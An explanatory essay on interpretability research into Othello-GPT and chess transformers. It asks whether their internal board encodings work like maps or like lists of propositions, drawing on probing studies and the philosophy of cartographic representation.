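# Are the Board Encodings in Othello and Chess Transformers Maps or Lists of Propositions?

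## What are Othello-GPT and its chess counterparts, and how are they studied?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to continue written records of Othello games, such as "C5 C6 D6", in which each item names the square where a player put a disc. The training data contains no boards, rules or disc colours. Yet researchers can recover what is on each of the board's 64 squares from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction.

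Researchers disagree about how the activations encode this information. The activations may hold 64 separate facts, one per square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, call this view a "bag of linear directions" and argue that it is incomplete, because they find one shared code for squares and another for colours, from which the separate facts can be composed. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report preliminary evidence for something closer to a map, a code whose arrangement mirrors the layout of the board. Judging these claims requires knowing the rules of the game, a little about how a transformer works, and what it means to read a board out of a list of numbers.

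### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Black moves first, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Play starts with four discs on the centre squares. Li and colleagues label rows with letters and columns with numbers, and give the legal opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which implies that black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4.

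A move in Othello is legal if the square is empty, it is that player's turn, and the new disc flanks at least one of the opponent's. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) separates these three conditions for its tests. The new disc flanks opposing discs when they form an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between it and another disc of the mover's colour. Flanking in one of the eight directions is enough, but the flanked discs in every direction flip to the mover's colour.

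Take the record "C5 C6 D6". Black's C5 flanks the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5, and D5 turns black. White's C6 flanks D5 along the diagonal against E4, and D5 turns white again. Black's D6 flanks it along the row against D4, and D5 turns black once more. All the discs now lie in a block of nine squares:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | black | white |
| **D** | black | black | black |
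| **E** | white | black | empty |

White has exactly two legal moves here, C4 and E6, and each flips two discs on different lines. B4, for example, touches the black disc on C5, but a white disc there would flank nothing, so the move is illegal.

Othello is hard to follow from a transcript because a square can change colour without being named, as D5 did three times in three moves. To work out a square's colour, the reader has to replay the flips. Telling whether a square is empty is much easier. Discs flip but never leave the board, so apart from the centre four, which are full from the start, a square is empty until its name appears in the transcript. Transcripts also don't mark passes, so when a player has no legal move, the other colour moves twice in a row.

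### Inside the transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network replaces each token with a list of 512 learned numbers, adds information about the token's place in the sequence, and passes the result through eight layers. Each token has its own residual stream, a running vector that starts as that list and to which each layer adds its results (Beckmann and Queloz).

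A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, eight per layer in Othello-GPT, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones. A head computes a "query" vector from the stream at the current move, and a "key" and a "value" vector from the stream at each move so far. It then adds the values to the current stream, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, operates within a single stream. Each of its neurons (2,048 per layer in the copy that Cao and colleagues use) takes a weighted sum of the stream's 512 numbers, passes it through a function that suppresses low values, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

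After the eighth layer, a final linear step turns the stream at the latest move into 60 scores, one per square, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the move that came next in the actual game.

Li and colleagues started Othello-GPT from random weights and gave each square an index number, so A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58. Nothing in this setup indicates that the board is a grid or that C4 lies directly below B4. If the activations reflect the board's layout, that layout must come from the training games or from the method researchers use to look for it.

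### Training and legal moves

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of the network on two sets of games. The championship set had about 140,000 games between expert players, taken from two online archives, and they used four fifths of these for training. The synthetic set had 20 million training games of random legal moves. Most later work uses the synthetic version.

Random games are useful because they remove strategy. When every legal move is equally likely, the best possible prediction gives equal probability to each legal square and none to the rest, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the trained network as doing this. In the position above, that means one half on C4 and one half on E6. Which moves are legal depends only on the current board and the player to move, so a network that computed those two things would have all it needs. A network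 might also predict legal moves well using many partial rules that usually give the right squares, so a high score would not show which method it uses.

For each position in games held out of training, Li and colleagues checked whether the network's top prediction was a legal move. It was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. The championship version may have done worse because its training set was far smaller, because its games involve strategy, or both. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-tested the released synthetic model on 1,000 new random games and found that its prediction was legal at 99.94% of positions, but at only 98.67% of those right after one of those unmarked passes.

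A harder test has the network play against itself, drawing each move at random from its own probabilities, so that even small probabilities on illegal squares eventually produce illegal moves. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 such games, and 885 were legal from start to finish. This is roughly one illegal move in 500, so the network usually plays legally but has not fully learned the rules.

The network might simply have memorised its training games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a fresh copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was 0.02%, and it cannot have memorised sequences it never received. The test is slightly weaker than it looks, because different move orders can lead to the same position, so some boards from the withheld games will have occurred in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge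 this but reply that the network receives only moves, never boards.

Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others in which the championship version predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The synthetic version did not treat identical boards differently, so conclusions about one version do not automatically apply to the other.

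Researchers build chess models the same way, by training a transformer on the written notation of games to predict the next move. Li and colleagues took the idea from Shubham Toshniwal and others, whose 2021 model learned to predict legal chess moves from transcripts. That model appeared to track the board, but the team did not examine what form the tracking took.

### Reading the board out of the activations

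Researchers in this field mainly use probes, which are small classifiers trained separately from the network being studied. They run many games through the trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and save the residual stream, a vector of 512 numbers, after each move. A program replays the same games to find the true state of a chosen square. The probe learns to predict that state from the saved vector, and the researchers score it on examples it did not train on.

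The simplest kind is the linear probe. It has 512 weights for each possible state of the square. To score a state, it multiplies each number in the stream by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then picks the state with the largest total. If *x* is the stream and *W* the table of weights, the probabilities are softmax(*Wx*). Li and colleagues also used a non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its probabilities are softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This probe can detect combinations of numbers that no single weighted sum captures.

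They asked both kinds whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time. These are the percentages of wrong answers after each layer, for the synthetic version and for a network with random weights:

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, trained | Non-linear, random weights | Non-linear, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
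| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Linear probes are barely more accurate on the trained network than on the random one. Non-linear probes are far more accurate on the trained network, and their errors shrink layer by layer until the seventh, as one would expect if the network builds up the board in stages. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way". The second claim turned out to be wrong, because linear probes succeed when discs are labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

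The random-weights columns show that a probe on an untrained network still cuts the error to about half of what guessing "empty" gives, because the activations preserve some trace of which moves came in. A decent score therefore shows very little by itself. Garg trained classifiers on plain summaries of the move record, with no network involved. Given only the move number and the position of the square, they reached 62% accuracy. Given also whether anyone had played on the square, which player, and how long ago, they reached 80% without computing any flips. Garg's own linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74%. The linear probe in the table never gets past 80% either, so its accuracy gives no evidence that the network tracks flips.

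The non-linear probe does beat the no-flips baseline. In Garg's replication it reached 89%, closing 45% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, though Garg notes that his probes had fewer training positions than the original ones. Li and colleagues' best probe, with an error of 1.7%, would close roughly nine tenths of the gap, if the slightly different test games are comparable.

A probe with a hidden layer can do some computing of its own, so the network may only supply the information from which the probe works out the board. Li and colleagues' control is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. On a random network, whose activations also carry traces of the moves, the same probe beats a linear one by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the layer. But the control cannot rule out that the trained network does most of the computation and the probe finishes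 it. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the sceptic's case with climate models. A well-informed classifier could locate jet streams in the state of a climate model that has no variable for them, but few people would say the model understands jet streams.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. Similarly, a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but that information may be a by-product. To find out whether the network's predictions depend on it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predicted moves change to match, as Li and colleagues went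 on to do.

Li later explained the project with a story that Beckmann and Queloz retell. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many games it starts calling out legal moves itself. On its perch the friends find two sorts of seeds that show the current position, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's calls change to fit. The story conveys well why decoding and editing belong together. But its seeds lie in a grid, with neighbouring squares side by side, and the experiments don't show whether the model encodes that arrangement. Li and colleagues' probes classify each square separately, so they could get all 64 right whether or not anything in the 512 numbers corresponds to one square being next to another.

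## How does a map differ from a list of propositions?

Two sheets of paper can record the same Othello position in different formats. Take the position after C5 C6 D6, with white to move, and label the discs from white's side, so that M stands for one of white's discs (mine) and T for one of black's (theirs). One sheet has a drawing of part of the board, with blanks for the empty squares:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
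|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | | T | M |
| **D** | | T | T | T |
| **E** | | M | T | |

The other sheet has seven sentences: "C5 is theirs. C6 is mine. D4 is theirs. D5 is theirs. D6 is theirs. E4 is mine. E5 is theirs." Anyone who can read both sheets can learn from either one who holds D4. Philosophers disagree about whether the sheets differ in any deeper way.

Their dispute grew out of one about the mind. In 1975 Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in sentence-like representations, a view called the language of thought hypothesis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, later arguments for it start from familiar features of human thinking. One is systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Another is productivity, the ability to think indefinitely many new thoughts.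 Sentences have both features because speakers build them from reusable words.

Frank Ramsey had offered a different view, that belief is a map by which we steer, and David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson took it up. Blumson (2012) explains in *Mental Maps* that maps are systematic too, since anyone who can understand a map with Collingwood east of Fitzroy can understand one with Fitzroy east of Collingwood. If thoughts were maps, people would therefore think just as flexibly. Blumson denies that this makes maps an alternative to language, because he thinks the two have the same kind of structure. In *Thinking with maps* (2007), Elisabeth Camp had rejected the premise that any system of discrete parts with rules for combining them is a language. She develops her case in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018), building on earlier work by Aaron Sloman and Michael Rescorla.

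### How the parts combine

Lewis suggested that a representation is language-like to the extent that its parts represent parts of what the whole represents. Blumson points out that maps pass this test, since the top half of a world map represents the northern hemisphere. The Othello grid passes too, but the test is weak. The French flag also passes, because its three bands stand for liberty, equality and fraternity, but knowing this doesn't help anyone read other flags. Fodor's stronger condition, that the same parts must appear in many representations, does explain systematicity. The grid also meets this condition, because T means the same on every square, just as "is theirs" means the same after every name.

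Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson thought that maps, unlike sentences, have no set of smallest meaningful pieces. One can cut a road map into a jigsaw in any number of ways, and none is the right one. But the smallest meaningful piece of an Othello board is plainly a single square. Camp rests her argument mainly on simple maps like this, such as seating charts, which combine a fixed set of markers with a fixed set of places. Of all maps, these most resemble lists. If the Othello grid still differs from the seven sentences, the difference can't come from the continuous shapes of roads and coastlines.

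Camp identifies four features of the way propositions combine. Each step joins a small number of separate items, usually one or two. The same operation works on almost anything. The items play unequal roles, so "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" mean different things. The result of one step can be used in another, which is how sentences can contain other sentences. She argues that maps show little of this.

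The clearest difference is that predication is more general than placing a marker on a map. English speakers can say "is theirs" of nearly anything, including D4, the next move or a mistake, whereas a T on the grid can only mean that one of their discs is at that place. On Camp's account, placing a marker has its own meaning, "X is here", and the restriction follows from that. She finds the restriction arbitrary if placement is treated as a kind of predication. She compares maps with family trees, where two lines that meet always mean common ancestry.

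The seven sentences use hardly any of the extra power, since none contains another and each joins one name to one predicate. For single squares, then, the grid and the list do nearly the same job, and this part of Camp's argument concerns what else a writer could express.

### Whether arrangement carries meaning

The seven sentences represent the same position in any order. With the grid, the effect of reordering depends on how people read it. Suppose someone swaps columns 4 and 5, keeping the number at the top of each. A reader who looks up D4 by its letter and number still gets the right answer, but a reader who relies on which squares look adjacent is misled. Row C now runs blank, T, blank, M, so that reader would not notice that placing a white disc on C4 would flank the black disc on C5. The grid is a list for readers who only look up squares, and a map for readers who take squares that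 touch on the paper to touch on the board.

The list contains more geometry than a list needs, because the names of the squares are coordinates. C5 and C6 share a letter and have consecutive numbers, so a reader who knows the convention can work out that they are neighbours. If the squares had arbitrary names, say Ada for C5 and Bruno for C6, the sentences would become "Ada is theirs" and "Bruno is mine", which record who holds each square but not where it is. Restoring the layout would take more sentences, such as "Bruno is directly to the right of Ada". A full board needs 210 of them, one for each pair of touching squares. The layout never changes, so they only have to be added once, but the grid doesn't need them at all.

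Removing the labels from the grid loses much less information than removing the names from the sentences. Camp imagines planning an estate to build after a lottery win. Her plan places the pond and gardens but has no scale or site, yet it still rules out some ways the estate could be. With its letters and numbers erased, the Othello grid still shows five of their discs in the shape of a plus sign, with one of mine at the upper right and one at the lower left. Erasing the names from the sentences leaves only five copies of "is theirs" and two of "is mine". Camp takes such cases as evidence that places on a map don't always work like names. An unlabelled map means roughly that there is some region where things are arranged like this.

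### What a blank square means

The grid is blank at E6, and readers take this to mean that no disc is there. The seven sentences don't mention E6, and that omission alone doesn't tell the reader whether the square is empty. In *Predication and cartographic representation*, Rescorla (2009) calls the reader's reaction to the map the Absence Intuition: if a marker for some property appears on a map, its absence from a place signifies that the place lacks the property. Predicates work differently, since "F(a)" leaves open whether anything else is F. Rescorla concludes from this contrast that attaching a marker to a place is a different way of combining symbols from attaching a predicate to a name.

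His target is the formal theory that Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi published in *Parts and Places* (1999). They treat the regions of a map as names and its colours as predicates. They also divide each map into "atomic stages", one for each colour, consisting of all the regions in that colour. As Blumson sets out the theory, an atomic stage is true if and only if

(a) the regions it colours represent places that have the corresponding property, and

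(b) the other places on the map lack that property.

A whole map is true if and only if all its atomic stages are true. On the Othello grid, the M stage is true exactly when white holds C6 and E4 and none of the other ten squares. Clause (b) gives the right result for blanks, but ordinary predicates have no such clause, and Rescorla takes this as a reason to reject the comparison with predicates.

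Blumson would drop clause (b) and explain the blanks by how people interpret each other. If two friends are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says that Portugal is too mountainous, the other can infer that Spain is not, although the remark doesn't literally mean that. Similarly, map readers assume that a cooperative mapmaker would have marked any mountains.

Rescorla anticipated this answer. He compares a map that has blank areas with a copy that has those areas cut out. Without clause (b), the two are true in the same circumstances, yet only the uncut map leads readers to infer that there are no mountains in those areas. Blumson replies that listeners can infer different things from remarks with the same truth-conditions. Adding "and Australia is Australia" to the remark about Portugal doesn't affect whether it is true, but it brings up Australia, so the listener may infer that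 Australia isn't too mountainous either. By the same reasoning, readers may infer something from a blank E6 that they wouldn't infer from a hole in the paper.

The intuition that a missing marker means a missing object is also weaker for some maps than for others. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022), which discusses Ben Bronner's work on the puzzle, gives the example of a map that marks only some national capitals. Readers call such a map incomplete and don't conclude that the unmarked capitals don't exist. Camp describes a sketch of the route to a party, with a petrol station marked just before a crucial turn. Nobody would take the sketch to mean that there are no other petrol stations on the way.

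Camp also discusses two theories that account for blanks without clause (b). Pratt's 1993 semantics adds a default rule to the truth-conditions of the whole map, requiring that the map leave out no instance of a feature it marks. The rule is not specific to maps, since a reader who applies it to the seven sentences, treating them as complete, can infer that E6 is empty. John Kulvicki proposes that markers come in families whose members exclude one another, as blue for water excludes green for land, and that having no marker from a family is also an option. This fits Othello well, because each square is exactly one of mine, theirs or empty.

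If a code represented a square as empty only by not representing a disc there, that would be weak evidence that the code is a map. A list can also work this way if its readers treat it as complete, and a map could instead have a marker on every empty square.

### Which relations come free

The difference is sharper when someone adds a marker. If someone writes an M on E6, the map also shows that the M is directly below D6, directly to the right of E5 and diagonally next to D5, without anyone having to add those relations separately. Camp calls this a "free ride", a phrase from the literature on diagrams, for which she cites Shimojima, Larkin and Simon, and Shin. In a logical language, the reader would have to infer the same relations step by step.

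Pratt's semantics makes explicit how spatial relations are inferred from individual locations. He treats each marker as a pair ⟨*X*, (*x*, *y*)⟩, where *X* is the symbol and (*x*, *y*) is its place on the paper. A function *I* gives the symbol's meaning, and another function, *μ*, gives the corresponding place in the world. The pair is true if and only if *I*(*X*) is located at *μ*(*x*, *y*). The pairs alone don't guarantee that *μ*(*x*+1, *y*+1) is a diagonal neighbour of *μ*(*x*, *y*), so Pratt's theory needs a separate condition on *μ*. The relations between discs then follow from the pairs and the condition together. Camp grants that this can produce the right truth-conditions, but she objects that it turns spatial relations into conclusions, whereas a map represents them directly.

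Camp accepts that what takes one reader effort may be automatic for another, so she compares maps and lists by what happens when information changes. Suppose the M on E4 should have been on E3. Redrawing it there also changes its position relative to every other disc. A list may state such a relation in a separate sentence, such as "one of mine is directly below D4". Changing "E4 is mine" to "E3 is mine" leaves that sentence in place, though it is now false. The list is then inconsistent but still well formed, whereas nobody could draw a map with the disc in its new place and the old relations intact.

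Camp uses the same test against Casati and Varzi. If a map is a conjunction of one-colour stages, then an M sheet and a T sheet lying side by side should be as good as the finished grid. But suppose white plays E6, which flips E5 and D6. Someone might add all three squares to the M sheet and forget to remove E5 and D6 from the T sheet, so that those two squares appear on both. Casati and Varzi can reply that under their rules separate sheets aren't one map, because regions on different sheets don't touch. Camp agrees, but concludes that the regions then form one map because of their spatial relations, not because of conjunction.

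The free ride covers spatial relations, because the paper and the board share them, but not Othello's flipping rule, which has no counterpart on the paper. Drawing an M on E6 does not flip E5 and D6. Someone has to apply the rule and redraw those squares, and might forget to. A system that keeps the colours right after every move, as Othello-GPT largely does, could use either a map or a list of propositions.

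A map doesn't have to be a physical drawing, either. The Brains Blog's *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's general definition of structural representation, in which a relation among the vehicles (the items that do the representing) represents a relation among the things they stand for. Camp allows for maps in a computer or a brain under similar conditions. Their function must be to represent a domain with a spatial structure, and operations on the relations among their elements must automatically change what they represent to match. A network's activations could therefore contain a map, even though nothing in them is literally to the left of anything else.

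### "Either D3 or D4 is mine"

Suppose a spectator learns that white holds D3 or D4, but not which. The list can record this by adding the sentence "D3 is mine or D4 is mine." The grid can't show it, because an M on D3 means that white holds D3, and an M on each square means that white holds both. The grid also can't show just that "D4 is not mine," which leaves open whether the square is theirs or empty, or that "white has a disc somewhere in column 3," which doesn't specify a square. In Camp's example, a map can show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun only by putting that person in a particular place.

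Mapmakers can work around this. Camp suggests stripes or flashing lights, so that stripes on D3 and D4 would mean "one of these". But the "or" then comes from the meaning someone has given to stripes, not from how the markers are combined. A second uncertainty of the same kind would need a second pattern, or readers couldn't tell which squares belong together, whereas the word "or" can be reused without any such change.

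Blumson regards the lack of an "or" as an accident of the maps people use, since other systems of pictures have full logical power. In Charles Peirce's graphs, writing two statements side by side means "and", and drawing a ring round a statement means "not". These two are enough to define every connective of classical propositional logic. "D3 is mine or D4 is mine" is written with a ring round each statement and a third ring round both. The graphs show that marks on a page can have logical structure, but it is less clear that maps could have it in the same way. Peirce could write his statements anywhere on the sheet, so he was free to use position to group them, whereas position on a map already represents location.

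Another way to handle uncertainty is to use several maps. In *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009), Rescorla discusses navigating robots whose maps have geometric rather than logical structure. Blumson describes these robots as assigning probabilities to different maps and revising those probabilities as evidence comes in. The spectator could do the same with one grid that has an M on D3 and another that has it on D4, each with a probability of one half. Blumson objects that a robot could assign probabilities to sentences just as well, so the probabilities, not the map format, explain its success.

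Othello gives little opportunity to test any of this. A complete record of moves fixes the state of every square, so someone who has followed the game correctly never needs a disjunction to describe the board. A representation without disjunctions could therefore be either a map or a list of propositions.

### The marks of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, defend the language of thought as a format that keeps turning up across psychology, from object perception to the reasoning of infants and animals. They give it six marks, which they think tend to occur together:

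- **Discrete constituents** are separable parts that each stand for something, as the words in a sentence do.
- **Role-filler independence** means that roles and fillers keep their identity when they recombine. "D4" is the same name in "D4 is mine" and "D4 is theirs", and "mine" is the same predicate for every square.
- **Predicate-argument structure** means that one part ascribes a property to whatever another part refers to.
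- **Logical operators** are items such as "not", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity** means that the representation can feed into many kinds of inference.
- **Abstract content** is content that doesn't depend on how things look or sound.

The Othello grid has several of these marks:

| Mark | Sentences | Othello grid |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | yes | yes, squares and markers |
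| Role-filler independence | yes | yes |
| Predicate-argument structure | yes | disputed: Blumson for, Rescorla and Camp against |
| Logical operators | yes, though the seven sentences have none | "and" at most, without special devices |
| Inferential promiscuity | yes | yes for spatial relations, less clear beyond them |
| Abstract content | yes | yes, since M depends on whose turn it is |

The entry on inference depends on what maps can do together with other representations. *Heterogeneous inferences with maps* (Aguilera, 2020) studies inferences that combine maps with other formats. Othello players regularly make such inferences, for example when a player uses the grid and the rule of the game in words to infer that white can play E6.

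Discrete constituents and role-filler independence don't distinguish a map from a list of propositions. The shared codes that Lee and colleagues report are evidence against a list of 64 unrelated facts, but a map could have shared codes too. Whether predicate-argument structure distinguishes the two formats is disputed. Logical operators are the only clear difference between them, and Othello seldom requires them.

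Research on animals also makes the distinction less clear. Kazanina and Poeppel argue that the cells rodents use for navigation, such as border cells, object cells and head-direction cells, provide key ingredients for a language of thought. If they are right, a brain could use the same components for maps and for something like sentences. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), by contrast, argue in *Mapping content* that the cognitive maps mammals navigate by are not conceptual states such as beliefs.

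### Are they two notations for the same thing?

The grid and the list may differ only in notation. The grid assigns one of three values (mine, theirs or empty) to each of the twelve squares in the drawing. Twelve sentences, such as "D4 is theirs" and "E6 is empty", can make the same assignment. There are 3¹², or 531,441, possible assignments, and each corresponds to exactly one grid and one set of twelve sentences. Many philosophers identify the content of a representation with the possibilities it leaves open. By that standard, the grid and the list have the same content. Camp accepts this, and allows that a long enough sentence could describe even a picture pixel by pixel.

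Blumson agrees that maps resemble what they represent, but thinks this resemblance explains why people use maps and does not affect how their parts combine. He compares maps with quotation, in which words stand for themselves. People might have adopted quotation because of that resemblance or by mere convention, but its syntax and semantics would be the same either way. Similarly, a community that noticed no likeness between maps and land could learn to use maps by convention, and its maps would have the same structure as ours. The commentary on The Brains Blog likens sentences to maps by treating predication as a case of structural representation. In "D4 is theirs", for example, the relation between the name and the predicate on the page represents the relation between a square and its state.

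Camp replies that format concerns how a representation works, which can't be determined from its content or the ink on the page. It depends on how people get information out of the representation, how they change it, and how a change to one part affects the rest. Grzankowski likewise holds that pictures have propositional content and differ from sentences in the vehicle that carries it. The half-updated list illustrates such a difference, because a person can make that mistake with sentences but not with a map.

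To decide which way of dividing a representation into parts is correct, Blumson follows Gareth Evans and looks at the separate abilities of the people who use it. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might learn the hundred meanings one by one, and another might learn the twenty words and how to join them. Both understand every sentence, but they learn and forget differently. If the second speaker forgets one predicate, she loses ten sentences at once. Similarly, someone could know the 192 possible facts about single squares on a full Othello board one at a time, or through 67 words, 64 for the squares and three for the states.

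The same test applies to layout. Someone who reads the grid as a map uses one ability everywhere, because a step to the right on the paper is always a step to the right on the board. Someone who works from arbitrary names for the squares and 210 sentences about neighbours could forget one sentence and keep the rest. On a complete board the two might answer every question equally well. But if the board gained a ninth column, the map reader could read it at once, while the list reader would need new sentences.

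Blumson and Camp are closer on this point than they first appear. Blumson claims that maps and sentences don't differ in ways that matter for explaining systematicity and productivity, but he allows that they may differ in other ways. Camp doesn't claim a sharp boundary between the two, since many real maps contain words, and graphs and musical scores are like maps in some ways and like language in others. They still disagree about whether the spatial relations among markers are part of a map's structure or only the reason people find maps convenient.

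A drawback of Camp's reply is that nobody can tell the format from the marks alone. Suppose a computer stores an Othello board as 64 numbers, row by row. One program finds the square to the right by moving one place along the sequence and the square below by moving eight, with a check for the edges. Another program uses the same 64 numbers but looks up each square's neighbours in a separate table. On Camp's criterion, the first program arguably uses the stored board as a map and the second uses it as a list. To tell the two programs apart, an experimenter would have to find out how each one finds neighbouring squares.

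## What would a map or a list look like inside a network's activations?

A program that stores an Othello board keeps each square at its own address in memory. Othello-GPT instead encodes the board in its residual stream, which holds 512 numbers after every move, and the state of one square can affect all of them. We need a way to identify what each square contributes to those numbers before we can ask whether the encoding is a map or a list.

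The usual way is to treat the board as a sum. Let *v*ₛ be the square direction for square *s*, and let *a*ₛ be 1 if the square is mine, −1 if it is theirs and 0 if it is empty. The part of the stream that encodes the board is then

*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*₆₄*v*₆₄

This is a simplification, because the stream also contains other information, and a network could use three unrelated directions for the three states of a square. But it expresses the main idea that each square makes its own contribution, whatever the other squares hold.

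The terms can be added in any order without changing the total, just as the sentences in a list can come in any order. The subscripts give no evidence of layout either, since the experimenter chose them. If the code is map-like, that must be because of how the 64 directions relate to one another. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product measures how closely their directions align. It is computed by multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding the results, and it is 1 when the vectors coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

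### Two codes for three squares

Take a strip of three squares, D3, D4 and D5, and an activation space with only three dimensions. Here are two possible sets of square directions:

| | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code A** | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| **Code B** | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | (0, 1, 0) |

All six vectors have length 1. In code A every pair is at right angles. In code B, D4 has a dot product of 0.5 with each of its neighbours, while D3 and D5, which don't touch, have a dot product of 0.

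Suppose D3 is mine, D4 is theirs and D5 is empty. Code A gives (1, −1, 0), which is the three states in order. Code B gives (1, 0, 0) minus (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), which is (0.5, −0.5, −0.71). Recovering the states from this takes some arithmetic. The state of D3 is the first number minus 0.71 times the third, or 1. The state of D4 is 1.41 times the third number, or −1. The state of D5 is the second number minus 0.71 times the third, or 0. These are all weighted sums, so a linear probe can decode all 27 possible strips perfectly under either code.

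If the vectors aren't labelled with their squares, we can recover which squares are adjacent from code B but not from code A. In code A, every pair of vectors has a dot product of 0, so all six ways of assigning the three vectors to squares fit equally well. In code B, the vector that overlaps with both of the others must belong to the middle square, which leaves two assignments that are mirror images of each other. On a full board where the overlap between directions depended only on the distance between squares, the possible assignments would fall from about 10⁸⁹ to eight, which are the rotations and reflections of the board. Code B resembles Camp's unlabelled plan of an estate, which still shows how things are arranged.

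Code A is closer to the ordinary program that Beckmann and Queloz describe for contrast. In that program, one square might be stored at address 1000 and its neighbour at address 5000, and separate rules determine which squares touch. *Representation in LLMs*, by the philosopher Fintan Mallory, calls representations "nominal" when their structure has no meaningful relation to the structure of what they represent, and code A would presumably qualify. A network with random directions would end up near code A, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product within about 0.04 of zero.

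The overlap in code B can also be useful. Suppose a neuron takes the dot product of the stream with D4's own direction. Under code A the result depends only on the state of D4, while under code B it is the state of D4 plus half the states of D3 and D5. Beckmann and Queloz describe this kind of leakage between overlapping features as interference, and it is unwanted if the neuron's output should depend only on D4. But if the output should depend on whether there are discs beside D4, the overlap provides that information without a stored list of neighbours. This is about as close as a vector comes to Camp's free ride, though whether the network uses the information is a further question.

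### Written directions and read-out directions

The directions in the table are the ones the network writes, in the sense that it adds them to the stream when a square has a certain state. A probe learns something else. It learns the vector with which to read a square's state back out, and this vector has to give 1 for its own square's direction and 0 for the others. For code A, the written and read-out vectors are identical. For code B, the arithmetic above gives the read-out vectors (1, 0, −0.71) for D3, (0, 0, 1.41) for D4 and (0, 1, −0.71) for D5. Their dot products with one another are:

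| | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D3** | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **D4** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **D5** | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

This is the inverse of the table of dot products for the written directions, and the same holds for any set of independent directions with read-outs in the same space. It happens because each read-out has to cancel the overlap between written directions. D4's written direction overlaps with D3's, so the read-out for D3 must point partly away from D4.

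Someone who plotted these read-out vectors and took similar ones to belong to neighbouring squares would get the strip wrong, because D3 and D5 look like neighbours and D4 looks like the odd one out. Inverting the table recovers the correct layout, but this is harder with real probes. Lee and colleagues point out that because a probe ends in a softmax, its weights can be shifted by a constant vector without changing its outputs. The weights also depend on which boards the probe saw in training, and in 512 dimensions a probe can read the same square in many ways. So the geometry of probe weights isn't a reliable guide to the geometry of what the network writes, though the two can agree.

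The difference also matters for editing. Lee and colleagues describe a simple intervention that adds a probe's weight vector for the desired state to the activations. In code B, adding the read-out vector for D3 would raise the reading for D3 by 1.5, but also lower D4 by 1 and raise D5 by 0.5. Adding the written direction would change only D3. For the tensor product probes they train on Othello-GPT, Lee and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, a generalised way of inverting a table of numbers, to turn a change in the decoded board back into a change in the activations.

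*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes linear representation, where activations are sums of feature directions, from the stronger claim of linear accessibility, where weighted sums of the activations can also recover the features. When there are more directions than dimensions, some directions must be weighted sums of others, so no set of weighted sums of the activations can separate them all exactly. This limit doesn't affect Othello-GPT if only the board is counted. Two independent directions can separate a square's three states, so 64 squares need at most 128 of the model's 512 dimensions.

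### Why a matching structure is not enough

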